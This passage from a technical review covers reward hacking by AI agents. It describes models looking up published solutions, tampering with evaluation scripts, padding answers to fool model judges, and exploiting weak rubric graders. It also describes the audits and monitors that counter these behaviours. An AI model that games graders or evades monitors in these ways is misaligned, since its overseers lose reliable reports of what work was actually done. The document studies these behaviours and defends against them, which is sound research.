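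The fall does not prove that the newer models are less willing to cheat. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to version history and the internet, so differences in setup could have contributed to the fall. The rates also cover only tasks that a model passed. If a newer model stops copying the answer and then fails the task, that task is no longer counted. This effect explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

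Whether an agent cheats can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Luo and colleagues report that the software company Cursor audited 731 sessions by Claude Opus 4.8 and found the agent looking up the published solution in 57 percent of them. In Gui's sealed environment, which had different tasks and no internet access, the same model made no clear attempt to find a published solution.

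## Exploiting graders, and what independent checks add

An agent can fool a test suite only by changing how its program runs or how the tests run. It can also fool a model that reads the code by changing how the code looks. Developers still use model graders because these graders can detect faults that no test covers, such as a patch that hides a symptom without fixing the cause.

### What a grader notices and what sways it

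In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore the code for each SWE-bench Verified task and write a rubric without access to the official tests. GPT-5 then scored patches against the rubric without running them. Qwen3-Coder wrote 16 patches per task, and submitting the highest-scoring one solved 54.2 percent of the tasks. Choosing a patch at random solved 39.6 percent, and choosing with tests written by the same kind of agent solved 49.0 percent.

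Some patches passed the official tests but scored poorly on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54 percent of the rubric-based criticisms of these patches were useful, and most of those concerned a missed root cause or edge case. The other 46 percent were not useful, often because the rubric required one particular fix. GPT-5 also made this classification, so it was partly checking its own judgments. Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished patches, so the coding model could not learn what earns a high score from the grader.

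Graders also respond to features unrelated to correctness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model judges on programs in five languages, changing only the programs' surface features. Longer variable names and comments vouching for the code typically made the judges more likely to accept a program, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. A comment such as "handles touching intervals correctly" would not change the interval function's test results, but it might lead a grader that overlooks the "<" to accept the function.

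An agent can discover such weaknesses by trial and error during training. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, trained an agent to carry out tasks in simulated smartphone apps. Their verifier uses rules to check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to judge free text. On search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final answer, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings of code. In one case, it had to find the contact with the most calendar events, but it sent a long string of conditional commands that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped the exploit.

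The agent learned from the reward which messages worked, so it didn't need access to the judge's instructions. Hiding the verifier's files nearly eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench, but would therefore offer less protection here. Combining a language model with rules helped more. On 450 hand-labeled sessions, 99 percent of those the combined verifier passed were correct, compared with only 53 percent of those a language model passed by itself.

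A judge can be exploited even when it is given the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen model had the correct answer in its prompt when it scored answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, and the trained model began adding excessive brackets and HTML tags.

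Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the model already produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 4 percent of attempts and is accepted 40 percent of the time earns 16 rewards per 1,000 attempts. One that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time earns nine, so the less convincing trick should spread first.

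The product identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The models were small and worked on mathematics, and the researchers had planted the patterns in the models' earlier training. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate before training, yet models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with only one of three for a judge that was 93.3 percent accurate. Good accuracy on ordinary attempts, which some trained critics have, is therefore weak evidence that a judge will resist exploitation when used as a reward.

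### Rubric training with weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader's errors grow during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the grader marked as met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

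Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If ten equally weighted criteria gained credit and the whole panel rejected four of them, the rate would be 40 percent. The rate is a conservative estimate because a credit counts toward it only if every panel member rejects it.

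The table compares two graders. The second column shows the share of each grader's judgments that wrongly marked a criterion as met in the untrained model's answers.

| Grader and subject | Wrong credits before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
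| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving until training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, but the medical result also held for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

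The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29 percent, it accepted a claim that was related to the required one but too vague or different.

A better grader did not solve every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. For the medical model trained with the strong grader, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9 percent was for being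 accurate or leaving something out.

### What carries over to code

These percentages don't apply directly to code agents, because a system can run their code, but the same mistakes could easily occur in code review. Suppose a rubric requires a function to "join intervals that overlap or touch". A grader that sees overlapping intervals handled correctly might credit the whole criterion despite the "<", whereas one test of touching intervals would reveal the error. For qualities that are hard to test, such as readable code or a patch without unnecessary changes, the risk is closer to the one in medicine and science.

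*The Verification Horizon* reports a direct example of grader exploitation in models trained to build web pages. Judges that saw only screenshots, or screenshots and source code, rewarded longer programs, and the models wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores. A rubric-based judge that used the same kind of evidence had ranked eight models much as people did, so agreement with people on finished work did not rule out this weakness.

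The researchers then built a judging system that interacts with the page. One model plans clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and a judge model examines the recordings together with the code. Training with this system produced better pages on the test set, and code length stayed stable. The judge still reads the source code, but a program can no longer earn credit for a button that does nothing just because the surrounding code looks thorough.

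### When accepted errors multiply

Whether the verifier is a grader or a test suite, a wrong pass gives bad work the full reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how such errors spread when the verifier is fixed and returns only pass or fail. They divide attempts into three groups:

- Correct attempts (G) do the task and pass.
- Accepted errors (H) pass without doing the task.
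- Rejected attempts (N) fail.

To isolate the effect of wrong passes, they assume that the verifier passes every correct attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes and q the fraction of passing attempts that are wrong. The chance that an attempt is correct is then p(1 − q). Plain gradient ascent in very small steps never lowers p, but it can raise q.

For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction of weight change that makes the group more likely fastest. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

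(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the dot product "leakage" and the other term "hack bias". Leakage is positive when a change that favors correct attempts over rejected ones also favors errors over correct attempts. Hack bias is never negative and increases with q, because errors contribute more to the update when they are more common. An increase in errors can therefore lead to further increases, unless leakage is negative enough to offset the hack bias.

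Suppose the model can write only three programs for the interval task, and none of the tests contains touching intervals. It writes the correct "<=" version 20 percent of the time, the faulty "<" version 30 percent of the time and a program that crashes the other 50 percent. A softmax turns one adjustable score per program into these probabilities. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, where q is the share of passes that are faulty, so that share grows whenever it is above half. Here q is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the sum of leakage and hack bias is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2.

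Following the updates in very small steps gives these results:

| Attempts that pass | Correct, with "<=" | Accepted error, with "<" | Share of passes that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 77.8% | 27.5% | 50.4% | 64.7% |
| 88.5% | 28.0% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| 94.5% | 25.8% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| 98.7% | 18.5% | 80.2% | 81.3% |

At first, both passing programs become more common as the crashing one disappears. Once few crashes are left to replace, the faulty program starts to replace the correct one. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show this turning point. If the two passing programs had started with their probabilities swapped, the share of errors would have fallen instead.

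The threshold of one half is specific to this example. In a larger simulation, where attempts shared features, correctness and reward rose together when 10 percent of the initial passes were wrong. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The condition is also consistent with Zhang's result with weak Python tests, where the share of wrong passes did not grow.

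### Why the verdicts cannot reveal the errors

Suppose the task description doesn't say whether touching intervals should merge. The verifier passes both programs, but the "<" program is wrong if the person who set the task wants them merged, and the "<=" program is wrong if that person wants them kept separate. In either case the model writes the same programs, receives the same rewards and goes through the same updates, so the training record is identical. Any monitor that relies only on that record must reach the same conclusion in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

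Moya and colleagues prove this for pass-fail verifiers in general. The result holds even if the record includes every attempt, every verdict, the model's probabilities and gradients, and anything calculated from them, so more detailed logs don't help. They also prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer errors without risking correct attempts. Making "<" less likely would remove errors in one case and correct programs in the other.

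This limit also applies to common safeguards, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The proof rules out only a guarantee that holds whatever the correct behavior is, so such safeguards can still work on particular tasks. In the mathematics experiment with the small judge, both that penalty and a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient prevented excessive exploitation.

Knowledge of the task can remove the ambiguity. If the description states that touching intervals merge, a reader can see that "<" is wrong even though the tests accept it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that uses such knowledge and doesn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. Changes in this gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91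 to 0.97, and showed roughly when training with the weak grader stopped helping. The measure uses information that the verdicts don't contain, namely the text of the rubric and the model's ability to follow it.

### More detail or new information

The theorem concerns pass-fail verdicts, but the same reasoning extends to richer messages from the same tests. If no test contains touching intervals, the "<" and "<=" programs return the same results on every test, so their pass rates and any output that reports those results are also the same. A list of the tested inputs could show that touching intervals are missing, but not how the program should handle them.

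Detailed output still helps repair behavior that the tests check. It can also expose a faulty test, as in the pylint task, but only to someone who compares it with the task description, which contains the information about correct behavior that the output lacks.

An audit or critique can add information about untested behavior if its author consults the specification or the person who set the task, but not if it only rewords the test output. A grader that reads the specification can also make mistakes, and if it returns pass-fail verdicts, the theorem applies to those as well. Mahmoud and colleagues saw only a rising reward in the weak grader's verdicts, and learned from the panel's separate judgments that much of the rise did not reflect real improvement.

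### Auditing some of the passes

Moya and colleagues tested audits on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model had to turn six digits into 12 using a table of replacement rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were sure to be right, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even if the other ten were wrong. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then used GRPO for 20 rounds.

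An audit shows whether an accepted answer is correct. The system uses the errors that audits find to estimate which weight changes make errors more likely, then adds a correction in the opposite direction. If it audits a quarter of the passes, it counts each error four times to account for errors in the passes it didn't audit. A refinement called projection removes the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate, so the correction shifts probability from errors to correct answers.

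The table shows averages over five runs on tasks held out of training.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audits of every pass, without projection | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Audits of every pass, with projection | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of passes, without projection | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Audits of a quarter of passes, with projection | 99.5% | 95.2% |

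Without audits, the reward rose nearly to its maximum while the model almost stopped doing the task. With projection, auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293 and kept nearly all of the benefit. Projection sped up the early stages. After five rounds with full audits, the model was correct 85.0 percent of the time with projection and 65.6 percent without it, but projection did not improve the final result.

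The task was well suited to auditing. Most errors probably came from the same habit of copying the hint, so catching one helped suppress the others. The audits were also always right. Software projects contain many unrelated errors, and a reviewer can miss some of them, so auditing the same share of the work would probably achieve less.

### Combining tests, judges and monitors

*The Verification Horizon* describes a trade-off among verifiers. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only part of what people want. Model judges cover more of it but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are reliable but too expensive to use on every attempt. For agents that repair software, the Qwen researchers kept tests as the main reward and added two checks.

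Before training, a quality judge explores each task's code and decides whether the description is clear and the tests match it. Removing the tasks it rejected improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Because this judge evaluates tasks and never scores attempts, the agent cannot influence its decisions.

During training, a monitor reviews how the agent obtained its patch. The final tests were not enough on their own because they passed agents that had looked up the answer more often than agents overall. In an analysis of earlier sessions, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 percent of sessions, and 72.3 percent of those passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all sessions. Agents tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3 percent of sessions, but only 41.5 percent of those passed.

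The monitor checks the commands, network requests and edits in each session for known shortcuts, such as opening the original pull request, and penalizes the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of sessions and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The commands were already in the training record, but the monitor adds a rule, independent of the test results, about which of them are legitimate.

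The table compares training with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one in which the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
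| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

With the monitor, the average pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, counting both clean and flagged passes. The monitored agent would look worse on the tests alone, although it passed about 20 more tasks per hundred without a known shortcut. In the run without the monitor, clean passes dropped sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high.

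The same monitor determined the penalty and which passes counted as clean, so some of the improvement could come from agents learning shortcuts that it did not detect. Regular updates to the list reduce this risk, but measuring it would require reviewers to audit a sample of the clean passes without relying on the monitor's rules.
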